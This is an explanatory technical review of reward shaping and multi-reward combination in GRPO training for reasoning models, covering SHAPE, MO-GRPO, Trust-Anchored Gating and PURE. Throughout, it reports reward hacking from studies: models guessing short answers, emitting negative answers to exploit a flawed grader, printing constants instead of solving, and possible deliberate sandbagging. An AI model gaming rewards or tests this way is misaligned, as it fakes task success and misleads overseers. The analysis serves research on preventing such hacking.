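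Potential-based shaping can help only if each step gets its own credit. One way is to credit each step with the total reward from that step onwards. The later potentials cancel as before, leaving the outcome minus the potential just before the step. In the example, the three steps get 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 if the diagnosis is right, and −0.2, −0.5 and −0.9 if it is wrong. The last step gets the largest penalty for a wrong answer because the model had a 90 per cent chance of success just before it.

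Subtracting the potential before a step also leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because the tokens in that step can't affect it. If the potential is reasonably accurate, the subtraction makes individual updates less noisy. PPO uses its value network, which GRPO dropped, for the same purpose.

Crediting each step with only its own added reward is riskier. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives an example of a two-token answer in which the potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so the added rewards are +1 and −1. These sum to zero over the answer, but if each token receives only its own reward, the update makes the first token more likely and the second less likely. The telescoping sum does not limit such an update.

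### Bonuses that the model keeps

Most of the rewards in earlier sections are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. For example, a trajectory that earns HyDRA's format or citation reward keeps those points at the end.

A designer can rewrite any bonus for text as a potential, because the state contains everything the model has written and the potential can be a running total of the bonus. But the theorem requires the potential to be zero at the end, so the last step must take back the whole total. For example, let Φ be 0.1 times the number of hypotheses the model has listed so far. Each new hypothesis raises the potential by 0.1 and so earns the model 0.1. A model that listed five hypotheses would earn 0.5 along the way and lose 0.5 when it answered. If it keeps the 0.5, the bonus can change which policy is best.

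*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) seems to make this mistake. It defines the potential as a learned score for the quality of the reasoning, sets that score to zero for the bare question, and adds up the differences. The sum equals the score of the finished response, which the paper adds to the correctness reward while claiming that the optimal policy is unchanged. As printed, the potential is zero at the start, but it should be zero at the finish. With that correction, GRPO would remove the bonus when it subtracts the group average.

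*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate but can still change which trajectories score best. A bonus for every step is worse because it can favour longer trajectories. By this reasoning, a format reward should do less harm than a reward for each additional hypothesis.

### How SHAPE estimates progress

In 2024, Amrith Setlur and co-authors proposed rewarding the steps of a language model's reasoning for progress, meaning the change a step makes to the chance of eventually answering correctly. Later methods have built on that idea. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, April 2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, presents the most elaborate one covered here.

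SHAPE cuts each trajectory into segments, eight for the smaller models and 16 for the largest. It places the cuts where the model was most uncertain about the next token, on the assumption that the reasoning could have gone another way there. At each cut, it makes the model answer immediately eight times, each within about 16 tokens. The potential is the share of those answers that are correct.

The advantage of segment k is

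A_k = R + α × (γ_k Φ(s_k₊₁) − Φ(s_k))

where R is the outcome reward, α is 0.3, and Φ(s_k) and Φ(s_k₊₁) are the potentials before and after the segment. Taken as printed, the formula gives useful feedback even when every answer in a group is wrong. A segment that raised the potential from 0.5 to 0.9 would still get a positive advantage of about 0.1.

The discount γ_k depends on the segment's length L_k:

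γ_k = max(0.9, 1 − 0.1 × L_k / L_ref)

A very short segment has a discount factor close to 1, and the factor falls to 0.9 for any segment that reaches the reference length L_ref. Ai and colleagues describe this as a tax on long segments, which rises with the potential. At a discount factor of 0.9, a segment that raises the potential from 0 to 0.3 receives a reward of 0.27 before multiplication by α, while one that raises it from 0.6 to 0.9 receives 0.21. The researchers want this difference because they consider a breakthrough on a confused attempt more valuable than polishing a nearly finished one.

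Finally, SHAPE weights the segment's advantage token by token. The weight is above 1 for tokens where the model was more uncertain than usual for that segment and below 1 for the others, to concentrate the update on decision points.

### Does the theorem still apply?

The theorem still holds even though SHAPE's potential is an estimate that changes as the policy improves. The intermediate potentials cancel as long as the same number is used on entering and leaving a state, and SHAPE meets this condition because it estimates the potential at each boundary once per trajectory. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee holds when the potential changes over time. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the learner's current estimate of future reward as the potential, though its convergence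 proofs cover only problems small enough to store a value for every state in a table.

SHAPE's length-dependent discount breaks the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged, because it applies to the potentials but not to the outcome reward. If every segment in the three-step example reached the reference length, the added rewards would be 0.25, 0.31 and −0.9, which sum to −0.34 instead of −0.2. A trajectory with the same potentials but shorter segments would lose less. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the discount alters the best policy and argue that this is intended, since the original objective doesn't penalize long answers. That goal is reasonable, but SHAPE then needs some other protection against short wrong answers.

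They prove that every right trajectory earns more in total than every wrong one if α is below 0.5. A right trajectory earns at least 1 − α and a wrong one at most α, so with α at 0.3 the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. The proof is sound for single trajectories but doesn't extend to policies, because a slightly less accurate but much briefer policy could still earn a higher average reward, as with the padded lists of hypotheses in the first section.

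A less obvious problem would remain even without the discount. SHAPE credits each segment with its own change in potential but not with later changes, so the cancellation in the proof doesn't occur and the accuracy of the potential matters.

Suppose the chance of a right answer on the spot is 20 per cent at the start of a problem. One opening segment writes down a plausible answer, which is right 80 per cent of the time whether the model stops there or continues. Another sets up an equation. That doesn't help a model that must answer immediately, so the potential stays at 0.2, but the full solution is right 90 per cent of the time. If we ignore the length discount, the average advantages of the two openings are:

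Plausible answer: 0.8 + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.98

Equation: 0.9 + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0.90

The update favours the opening that leads to fewer right answers. If the potential had measured the chance of *eventual* success, the equation would have raised it to 0.9 and earned 1.11. *PGPO* (2026), which trains models on multi-turn tasks, also computes its advantage from one-step differences in estimated potentials, and cites the classical theorem as an inspiration.

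### Was the older progress reward easier to exploit?

Ai and colleagues compare SHAPE with MRT, a 2025 method from Qu and colleagues that also estimates potentials by making the model answer early. In their description, MRT gives segment k the advantage

A_k = R + α × (R − Φ(s_k))

They argue that this invites *sandbagging*, where a model could deliberately reason its way into a hopeless position and then collect a large bonus for recovering.

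That would be a danger if training credited every segment with the sum of the bonuses, since low potentials along the way would raise the sum. But the formula gives each segment only the potential at its own start, which that segment can't affect, so a segment that ruins a promising attempt gets no share of the bonus for the later recovery. The term in brackets is the safe form of step-by-step credit described above, the outcome minus the potential before the step. In the equation example, it would give the better opening 1.11 and the other 0.98, even with the same inaccurate potential.

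The evidence for sandbagging is a training curve. The share of segments that lowered the potential fell steadily under SHAPE, while under MRT it fluctuated and sometimes rose sharply late in training. Deliberate detours could produce this pattern, but so could unstable training. Counting how often these drops came before large recoveries would have helped distinguish the two.

### What SHAPE achieved

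Ai and colleagues trained three models with each method and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, followed by the average number of tokens per answer.

| Base model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1 (6,111) | 51.9 (4,632) | 54.7 (4,165) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6 (5,416) | 57.1 (4,238) | 59.4 (3,765) |
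| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 (9,650) | 74.2 (8,295) | 77.5 (7,404) |

SHAPE was 2.6 to 3.8 points more accurate than GRPO and used 23 to 32 per cent fewer tokens. The paper reports no repeated training runs, but the gains appear on all three models and all five benchmarks. On programming problems, the three models also gained 2.3 to 3.2 points over GRPO without any training on code. Estimating the potentials at eight points instead of one added about 17 per cent overhead to training.

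The length discount explains only part of the saving in tokens. MRT, which has no length penalty, achieves 60 to 76 per cent of the reduction from GRPO to SHAPE. But when the researchers replaced the discount with a fixed 0.9, which discounts short and long segments equally, answers grew by 13 per cent on one set of competition problems and 22 per cent on another. When they let the discount fall as low as 0.7, answers became much shorter and they reported that performance collapsed.

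They attribute the collapse to a change in the sign of the shaping reward. A segment that raises the potential from 5/8 to 7/8 receives +0.163 at a discount factor of 0.9 but −0.013 at 0.7, so at 0.7 the model loses reward for making progress. They call the collapse mathematically inevitable, but that is too strong, because the loss is about 0.004 after multiplication by α, while a right answer adds 1 to the same segment's advantage. The larger penalty on long segments in general seems a likelier cause than the sign of this one term.

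SHAPE's published ablations vary the discount in four ways but never set it to 1, where the shaping term would have the form that Ng and colleagues proved leaves the best policy unchanged. Without that run, it is hard to tell how much of SHAPE's accuracy gain comes from rewarding progress and how much from discouraging long answers.

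## What happens when the rewards are simply added?

The usual way to combine several rewards is to give each one a weight and add them up, as HyDRA does with its six. With a correctness reward r_c and one intermediate reward r_b, the total is

R = w_c × r_c + w_b × r_b

A designer who cares most about correct answers can make w_b small. In GRPO this helps less than it appears to, because the algorithm rescales the total reward within each group, which can undo the effect of the small weight.

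### How GRPO cancels a weight

Suppose the policy writes four wrong diagnoses for the patient with chest pain, and one of them earns an intermediate reward for citing the swollen calf.

| Weight | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage with citation | Advantage without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.01, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0025 | 0.00433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

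The weight cancels because, as the first section showed, scaling every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. The weight would matter only if it were close to the tiny constant ε. With either weight, the update favours the wrong diagnosis with a citation as strongly as it would favour the only right diagnosis in a group.

The weight does matter when one of the four diagnoses is right. Suppose the right diagnosis has no citation, one wrong diagnosis has a citation, and the other two earn nothing. The cited wrong diagnosis then has an advantage of +0.30 if the weight is 0.5, but −0.42 if the weight is 0.1. A small weight therefore works only in groups that contain a right diagnosis.

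Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it preserves the weight. In the group of four wrong diagnoses, a weight of 0.01 gives advantages of 0.0075 and −0.0025.

Some designers add a reward partly to get an update from groups like this. Wang and colleagues, who trained models on questions about ethics and public opinion, use the sum δ × accuracy + (1 − δ) × diversity. They point out that the diversity term makes the scores differ when the accuracy rewards are all equal, so training can continue. But in a group of wrong answers, the update then depends on diversity alone. They also cite the potential-based shaping theorem to support their claim that the diversity reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover their reward, because the model keeps the diversity points at the end.

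### Giving every reward the same influence

When a group contains many different scores, the reward that varies most has the most influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate the correlation between a single reward R_i and the advantage A in a very large group:

Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ × σ_i)

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and X_i is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are unrelated, X_i is zero and reward i's correlation with the total is σ_i / σ. In one simulation, two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of √26, about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

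When rewards are simply added, one that is rarely earned can have little influence on the advantage. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). If 2 per cent of diagnoses are right and half contain a citation, the standard deviations are 0.14 for correctness and 0.5 for citations. If the two rewards are uncorrelated and have equal weights, their correlations with the advantage are 0.27 for correctness and 0.96 for citations.

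MO-GRPO removes this imbalance by normalising each reward separately before adding:

A = Σ (R_i − mean of R_i) / (standard deviation of R_i)

With K unrelated rewards, each one now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage.

Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on translation from English into Japanese, with automatic scores for accuracy and for the readability of the Japanese. GRPO raised the readability score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it rewrote the English sentence in simpler English and scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO raised both scores slightly, readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. When GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the untrained model's, it preferred those of the MO-GRPO model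 68.8 per cent of the time and those of the GRPO model 35.6 per cent of the time.

MO-GRPO also had the best result with the other two base models, though plain GRPO beat the untrained model there. In a separate experiment, a small network had to choose among 50 options using three noisy rewards, and MO-GRPO found good options faster. This experiment is weaker evidence about conflicting goals because the three rewards favoured the same options on average and differed mainly in how noisy they were.

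MO-GRPO gives the rewards equal influence, but a designer can't use weights to rank them by priority. Multiplying one reward by 100 leaves the advantages unchanged, which also saves tuning. The next table uses the earlier group with one right diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | GRPO, citation weight 0.1 | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no citation | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Wrong, with citation | −0.42 | 1.15 |
| Wrong, no citation (two) | −0.65 | −1.15 |

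GRPO with a small weight discourages a wrong diagnosis that has a citation, whereas MO-GRPO encourages it as much as the right one. A designer could apply the weights after normalising each reward. If all four diagnoses in a group were wrong and only one had a citation, a weight of 0.1 would then give that one an advantage of 0.17 rather than 1.73. The update would be smaller, but it would still push only towards citations.

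### Why the easier reward wins

In the October preprint *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove that treating two rewards equally can make GRPO stop optimizing the harder one, even when both measure something worthwhile.

The proof uses a simplified model with one prompt and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward could be for correctness and the auxiliary reward for brevity. The policy chooses among three actions. The first earns no reward. The *easy action*, such as writing a bare guess, always earns the auxiliary reward. The *task-focused action*, such as working through the problem, is an attempt to earn the primary reward.

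The *compatibility*, η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and is the same for the easy and the task-focused action. The *success rate*, ρ, is the chance that the task-focused action earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both. The table gives the probabilities for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9.

| Outcome | Easy action | Task-focused action |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 0.10 | 0.10 |
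| Right but long | 0 | 0.81 |
| Wrong but short | 0.90 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0.09 |

If we add the rewards, the easy action earns 2 × 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.10 on average, and the task-focused action earns 2 × 0.10 + 0.81 = 1.01. Guessing therefore earns more, although guesses are right 10 per cent of the time and worked solutions are right 91 per cent of the time. The difference of 0.09 comes from the cases where the task-focused action earns nothing. In general, the difference is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), which is positive unless the task-focused action always succeeds or the two rewards always come together.

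The theorem applies to any *symmetric* rule, meaning one that gives the same result when the two rewards are swapped. It also assumes that earning one reward is better than earning neither, and that earning both is at least as good as earning one. Under these conditions, if η and ρ are below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the easy action to 1 from any starting policy.

The proof compares the two actions outcome by outcome. Both have the same chance of earning both rewards. In the remaining cases, the easy action always earns one reward, while the task-focused action earns one only with probability ρ. GRPO's advantage never falls when a response's own reward rises, so the easy action has the higher expected advantage under any current policy. Training also reinforces the easy action more often as the policy chooses it more.

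The easy action can take a long time to become dominant. Li and colleagues calculated the average updates for groups of eight, starting from a policy that chose the task-focused action 45 per cent of the time and the easy one 5 per cent. The task-focused action became more likely at first, so a developer who stopped training early would have seen only improvement. The easy action later overtook it and reached 99 per cent after 10,235 updates.

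Whether the result counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wants. If only correctness matters, the easy action is worse whenever ρ is above zero. But if the designer values brevity as much as correctness, the policy has learned the intended behavior.

The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO's advantage depends on which reward a response earned, not only on the total. In the numerical example, MO-GRPO also ended with the easy action after 7,186 updates. When Li and colleagues raised the compatibility to 0.2, MO-GRPO kept the task-focused action from the same start, though not from every start. With a success rate of 0.75 or lower, it was vulnerable at every compatibility they tested up to 0.6. Separate normalisation therefore helps only when the policy already succeeds at the task most of the time.

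### How small would the weight have to be?

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of w. When a response doesn't earn both rewards, the easy action earns w and the task-focused action earns an average of ρ, the model's success rate. The task-focused action therefore earns more only if w is smaller than ρ. A weight of 0.1 is safe on a problem the model solves half the time but not on one it solves once in twenty attempts.

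This condition is exact for Dr. GRPO. In GRPO, the weight must be even smaller for hard prompts, because more of their groups contain no right answer, and the weight cancels out in those groups. At a success rate of 0.1, eight genuine attempts all fail 43 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weights for groups of eight when no response can earn both rewards.

| Success rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, task-focused start | GRPO, easy start |
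|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

The task-focused start chooses that action 85 per cent of the time, and the easy start chooses the easy action 60 per cent of the time. A value of 1 means that any weight below the correctness weight is safe, and 0 means that the easy action won at every weight tested, down to 0.001. At a success rate of 0.2, no tested weight was safe, even for the task-focused start.

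Training sets mix easy and hard prompts, so a single weight would have to suit the hardest of them. Preferring short wrong answers does no harm by itself on a prompt the model can never solve, but the same network handles all prompts, so a habit of guessing learned on hard prompts could spread to easier ones.

### From the model to real training

Li and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. In mathematics, they combined a reward for correct answers with either a reward for brevity or a reward for any negative final answer, which imitates a flaw in a grading program. In programming, they combined a reward for passing all the tests with either a reward for speed or a reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

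The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B in mathematics, where the brevity reward went to responses under 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts is right.

| Training reward | pass@4 | Accuracy on one attempt | Share of short responses | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.503 | 0.199 | 310 |
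| Equal sum | 0.220 | 0.207 | 1.000 | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 0.202 | 1.000 | 9 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.581 | 0.438 | 0.705 | 175 |

The models trained on sums wrote only an answer. When the researchers asked the smaller Qwen3-1.7B for the remainder of 46^925 divided by 21, the version trained on the equal sum answered "1" in eight tokens. The version trained with Trust-Anchored Gating, their own method, reduced 46 to 4, simplified the exponent and found the correct remainder, 4. In the table, the models trained on sums did hardly better with four attempts than with one, so they must have given nearly the same guess each time.

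The researchers limited responses to 512 tokens, and the untrained model's responses averaged 497, so the limit probably cut off many answers and lowered its score. Correctness-only training is therefore the better comparison.

Adding accuracy and the share of short responses with equal weight ranks guessing highest. The total is 1.21 for the guessing policy trained on this equal sum, 1.14 for the gated policy and 0.70 for the policy trained on correctness alone.

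The weighted sum, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, ranks the policies sensibly. The correctness-only policy scores 0.47, the gated policy 0.46, and the guessing policy, which was trained on the weighted sum itself, only 0.28. GRPO can therefore fail to find a good policy even when the reward ranks policies correctly. We would expect this if the weight cancels in groups where every answer is wrong.

A weight that works for one model can also fail for another. With the reward for negative answers, the same 0.9 and 0.1 weights gave Qwen3-4B a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 it got from the correctness reward alone. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.040 with those weights. Every reduced weight the researchers tried on it, from 0.5 down to 0.1, eventually led to nearly 100 per cent negative answers. The smaller model solves fewer problems, so its safe weight should be smaller too.

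Programming results were similar. Adding the speed reward with equal weight reduced Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350. Trust-Anchored Gating scored 0.595, and its programs ran in 434 milliseconds on average, compared with 486 for correctness-only training. In one example, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the equal sum, wrote a program that printed a constant without reading its input.

The brevity reward did less harm to the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had a limit of 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy was 0.579 with the equal sum, 0.663 with gating and 0.708 with correctness alone. But with the reward for negative answers, its accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training for most of the run, then collapsed to 0.044.

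Collapse was common in these experiments, but in at least one case chance decided whether it happened. Li and colleagues included a "soft AND" rule that, for rewards of 0 and 1, gives the same advantages as adding, so runs with it are unintended repeats of the equal sum. On the Qwen models the repeats agreed closely. On Llama-3.1-8B with a brevity reward, the equal sum kept an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, while its repeat fell to between 0.26 and 0.29. The successful run learned to reason within the 128-token limit for that model and did about as well as gating, which reached 0.627.

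### Protecting one reward

Trust-Anchored Gating gives credit for the auxiliary reward only when a response also earns the protected reward, or *anchor*. With correctness as the anchor and brevity as the auxiliary reward, the total is

R = r_c × (1 + λ r_b) / (1 + λ)

The experiments used λ = 1, so a wrong response earns 0, a long correct response earns 0.5 and a short correct response earns 1. In the example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy action now earns 0.10 on average, and the task-focused action earns 0.10 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505.

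Li and colleagues prove that, when the primary reward is the anchor, GRPO drives the probability of the task-focused action to 1 for any positive λ, provided the action sometimes succeeds. A wrong answer always gets the lowest possible score, so it never receives a positive advantage. For the same reason, a group of four wrong diagnoses produces no update, even if one of them uses the evidence well.

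Developers usually know which reward matters most, but the method can also choose the anchor. It makes a copy of the starting model for each reward and trains each copy on that reward alone for 300 steps. It then measures how far each copy has drifted from the starting model and protects the reward whose copy drifted least. The drift is

D = E[log π_T(y) − log π_0(y)] / E[length of y]

where the trained copy π_T writes the text y, π_0 is the starting model, and E is an average over many responses. The reasoning is that an easily exploited reward leads to strange responses that the starting model would almost never write.

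In all eight comparisons on the two Qwen models, the copy trained on correctness drifted least, and the copies trained on auxiliary rewards drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far. Drift has to be measured on text that the trained copy writes. For Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, this gave a drift of 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. On text from the starting model, which rarely contains a bare guess, the drift was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, so the method would have protected brevity instead.

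A reward that causes little drift doesn't necessarily deserve protection, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For example, HyDRA's model may already follow the format nearly every time after the supervised stage, so training on the format reward alone would hardly change it. The method could then choose format as the anchor and give credit for any well-formatted answer with good citations. The experiments always compared correctness with one or two artificial rewards, so they don't test this situation.

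### What the three-action model leaves out

The theorem assumes that compatibility and the success rate stay fixed, but real training can change both. Gating raised the share of Qwen3-4B's responses that were both correct and short to 0.332, from 0.118 with correctness-only training. A similar change occurred under the plain sum in the Llama run that learned to reason briefly, and the three-action model has no action to represent it.

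The theorem also describes average updates over unlimited time with two rewards that are each 0 or 1, while HyDRA has six rewards with unequal weights, some of which give partial credit. HyDRA's grounding reward may help the model answer correctly, which would make its rewards more compatible than rewards for correctness and negative answers. The result is a good reason to check accuracy throughout training, but it doesn't mean that every system that adds its rewards will collapse.

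The main experiments also left out the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. When Li and colleagues added a weak penalty to the equal sum, the Qwen models still collapsed. A strong penalty kept the models near their starting accuracy, so it prevented learning as well as reward hacking.

### A faulty measure or an easy one

Li and colleagues' auxiliary rewards illustrate two causes of reward hacking. The reward for negative answers measures the wrong thing, since a minus sign doesn't make a solution better. The readability score has a similar fault when it gives 0.99 to an English sentence in a test of Japanese translation. A better measure would fix the problem in both cases.

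The brevity reward causes trouble because a model can earn it by writing a short answer that doesn't solve the problem. The reward already measures length accurately, and a user may well want short answers, so the designer has to change how the rewards combine or make the task easier for the policy to solve.

These remedies address different problems. Gating the brevity reward on correctness stops a policy from earning it with wrong answers, but doesn't help if the grader marks wrong answers as correct.

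Process reward models can suffer from both problems. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models are prone to severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning because their scores are noisy, possibly because labelled steps are scarce. But even accurate step scores can cause hacking if training adds them up.

### Adding up the steps

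Suppose a diagnosis has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, which add up to 2.0. If the model restates the patient's symptoms five times and earns 0.9 each time for accuracy, the sum rises to 6.5, even though the weak step remains and the diagnosis is no better. Scores for the quality of each step don't cancel out over such repetition the way changes in potential would.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) presents PURE, which uses the lowest step score instead of the sum. The five restatements leave the minimum at 0.3. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so padding doesn't increase the reward.

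Credit for each step works as follows. If step w has the lowest score, that step and every step before it receive its score. Later steps receive 0. The earlier steps share the blame because they led the model to the bad one. In practice, PURE uses a smoother version, which multiplies each step's score r_i by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

r_i* = r_i × e^(−r_i/T) / Σ e^(−r_j/T)

The temperature T controls how closely this approaches a strict minimum. Each step's credit is the sum of the adjusted scores from that step onwards.

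Cheng and colleagues give an example from training in which the model spends three steps planning and then six trying to solve the problem. The table compares the two kinds of credit, with T set to 1 and before any baseline is subtracted.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
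| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving, wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving, wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving, wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solving, wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum rewards the planning and penalizes every step of the attempted solution. A policy trained this way learns to plan without solving anything. PURE penalizes all nine steps, the first mistake most heavily. It therefore loses part of the advantage of step scores, because it also makes the sound planning steps less likely.

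The researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K and tested PURE on three Qwen2.5 models. Summing the step scores made training collapse almost at once. With PURE, training on process rewards alone reached about the same performance as rewarding correct answers, in about 30 per cent of the steps. The best model came from adding 10 per cent verifiable rewards to the process rewards. It averaged 53.3 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks and scored 82.5 per cent on AMC23, or 33 of its 40 problems.

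Using the minimum also has a weakness, because a response with fewer steps has fewer chances to contain a bad one. Besides policies that planned without solving, Cheng and colleagues observed some that reduced their responses to a single step or none. To address the single-step answers, they changed the baseline that training subtracts from the credit. Even with correctness checks, long, repetitive responses that the checker marked as correct could make training collapse within five updates.

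### Using the lowest of several scores

In *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to different kinds of reward within a step, for questions about images. They argue that when the rewards are averaged, a high score for logic can hide a detail the model invented about the picture.

Suppose one step scores 0.95 for logic, 0.95 for coherence and 0.20 for agreement with the image, while another scores 0.65 on all three. The averages are 0.70 and 0.65, so averaging favours the step that misreads the image. Lv and colleagues instead score a step by its largest shortfall from an ideal z, plus a small share of all its shortfalls:

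g = −max(z_j − v_j) − 0.1 × Σ (z_j − v_j)

Here v_j is the step's score on dimension j. If the ideal score is 1 on every dimension, the misreading scores −0.89 and the balanced step about −0.46, so the balanced step now ranks higher.

They use this score to search for good reasoning trajectories, then train an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the better ones. The full method reached 79.7 per cent on the validation set of M3CoT, a benchmark of reasoning about images, compared with 75.3 per cent when the search used a weighted sum. It is unclear from the ablation whether the weighted-sum version included the final preference training. Without that training, the version that used the lowest score reached only 73.6 per cent, so the comparison is weak evidence that the lowest score works better than a weighted sum.

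Taking the minimum of the rewards also fails to give correctness priority over the others. Li and colleagues tried it with correctness and brevity, so that only short, correct answers received any reward. Qwen3-4B again learned to guess, and 20.5 per cent of its responses were correct and short. The gated policy reached 33.2 per cent, so it would have received more reward under the minimum rule than the policy trained on that rule. Guessing was an easy way to get some reward early in training, and the model kept doing it.

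## Does it help to pay for good reasoning only when the answer is right?

When the second reward was for brevity, Trust-Anchored Gating kept models from guessing. Several systems gate a reasoning score in the same way, counting it only if the final answer is right. They differ in how they treat a right answer with poor reasoning.

### Three strict gates

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, trained a model to write programs. A later version of the paper calls the method ReCode. Its reward is

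R = f + c + c × t

where f is 1 if the format is correct, c is 1 if the program passes every test, and t is a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning. With the correct format, a failing program earns 1 however good its reasoning is, and a passing program earns between 2 and 3.

A second model supplies t. To train it, the researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model write reasoning for programming problems, then write an improved and a degraded version of each text. The degraded versions contain deliberate flaws, such as factual errors, missing steps and digressions. The scoring model learned to prefer the better text in each pair.

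Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, use a gate for mathematical problems that mostly ask for a proof. A judge, the model o3-mini, decides whether the proof is right and rates its reasoning p from 1 to 5. A wrong proof earns 0, and a right one earns

0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)

The paper gives the range for right answers as 0.6 to 1.0, but the lowest rating is 1, so a right answer earns at least 0.7.

Peh, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *H-GRPO*, have a stricter gate for questions about the positions of objects in images. The model divides each question into sub-questions, answers them, and draws a box around the evidence for each answer. A matching procedure pairs these steps with the steps of a reference solution in whatever order gives the highest total. It scores each pair for similar wording and overlapping boxes. The average score S counts unmatched steps as zero, and the reward is

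R = 0.1 × f + c × max(0, S − 0.5)

Suppose the model writes two steps that match the reference with scores of 0.6 and 0.7. S is 0.65, so a right answer earns 0.15 on top of the format reward. If the model adds a third step that matches nothing, S falls to 1.3/3, or about 0.43, and a right answer earns no more than a wrong one.

The next table compares the three formulas on a group of four answers. Two are wrong, one is right with the worst possible reasoning score, and one is right with the best possible score. All four have the correct format, so the format reward cancels out.

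| System | Rewards without format | Advantage, right answer with worst reasoning | Advantage, right answer with best reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCode | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.30 | 1.51 |
| H²R | 0, 0, 0.7, 1 | 0.63 | 1.31 |
| H-GRPO | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | −0.58 | 1.73 |

In this group, ReCode and H²R still reinforce a right answer with poor reasoning, while H-GRPO discourages it as much as a wrong answer. H-GRPO's rule excludes many lucky guesses, but it also excludes correct solutions that reach the answer differently from the reference. This could happen often. On one part of the RoboSpatial benchmark, the trained model's average similarities and box overlap imply an S score of only about 0.47 if every reference step has a box, though scores on the training questions may have been higher.

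### ReCode against plain GRPO and a softer gate

Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ReCode and with plain GRPO, which used only the format and test rewards. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. The average also includes the basic versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 84.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
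| MBPP+ | 71.7 | 75.1 | 76.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8 | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BigCodeBench, full | 41.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 18.2 | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Average of nine | 50.4 | 54.9 | 57.4 |

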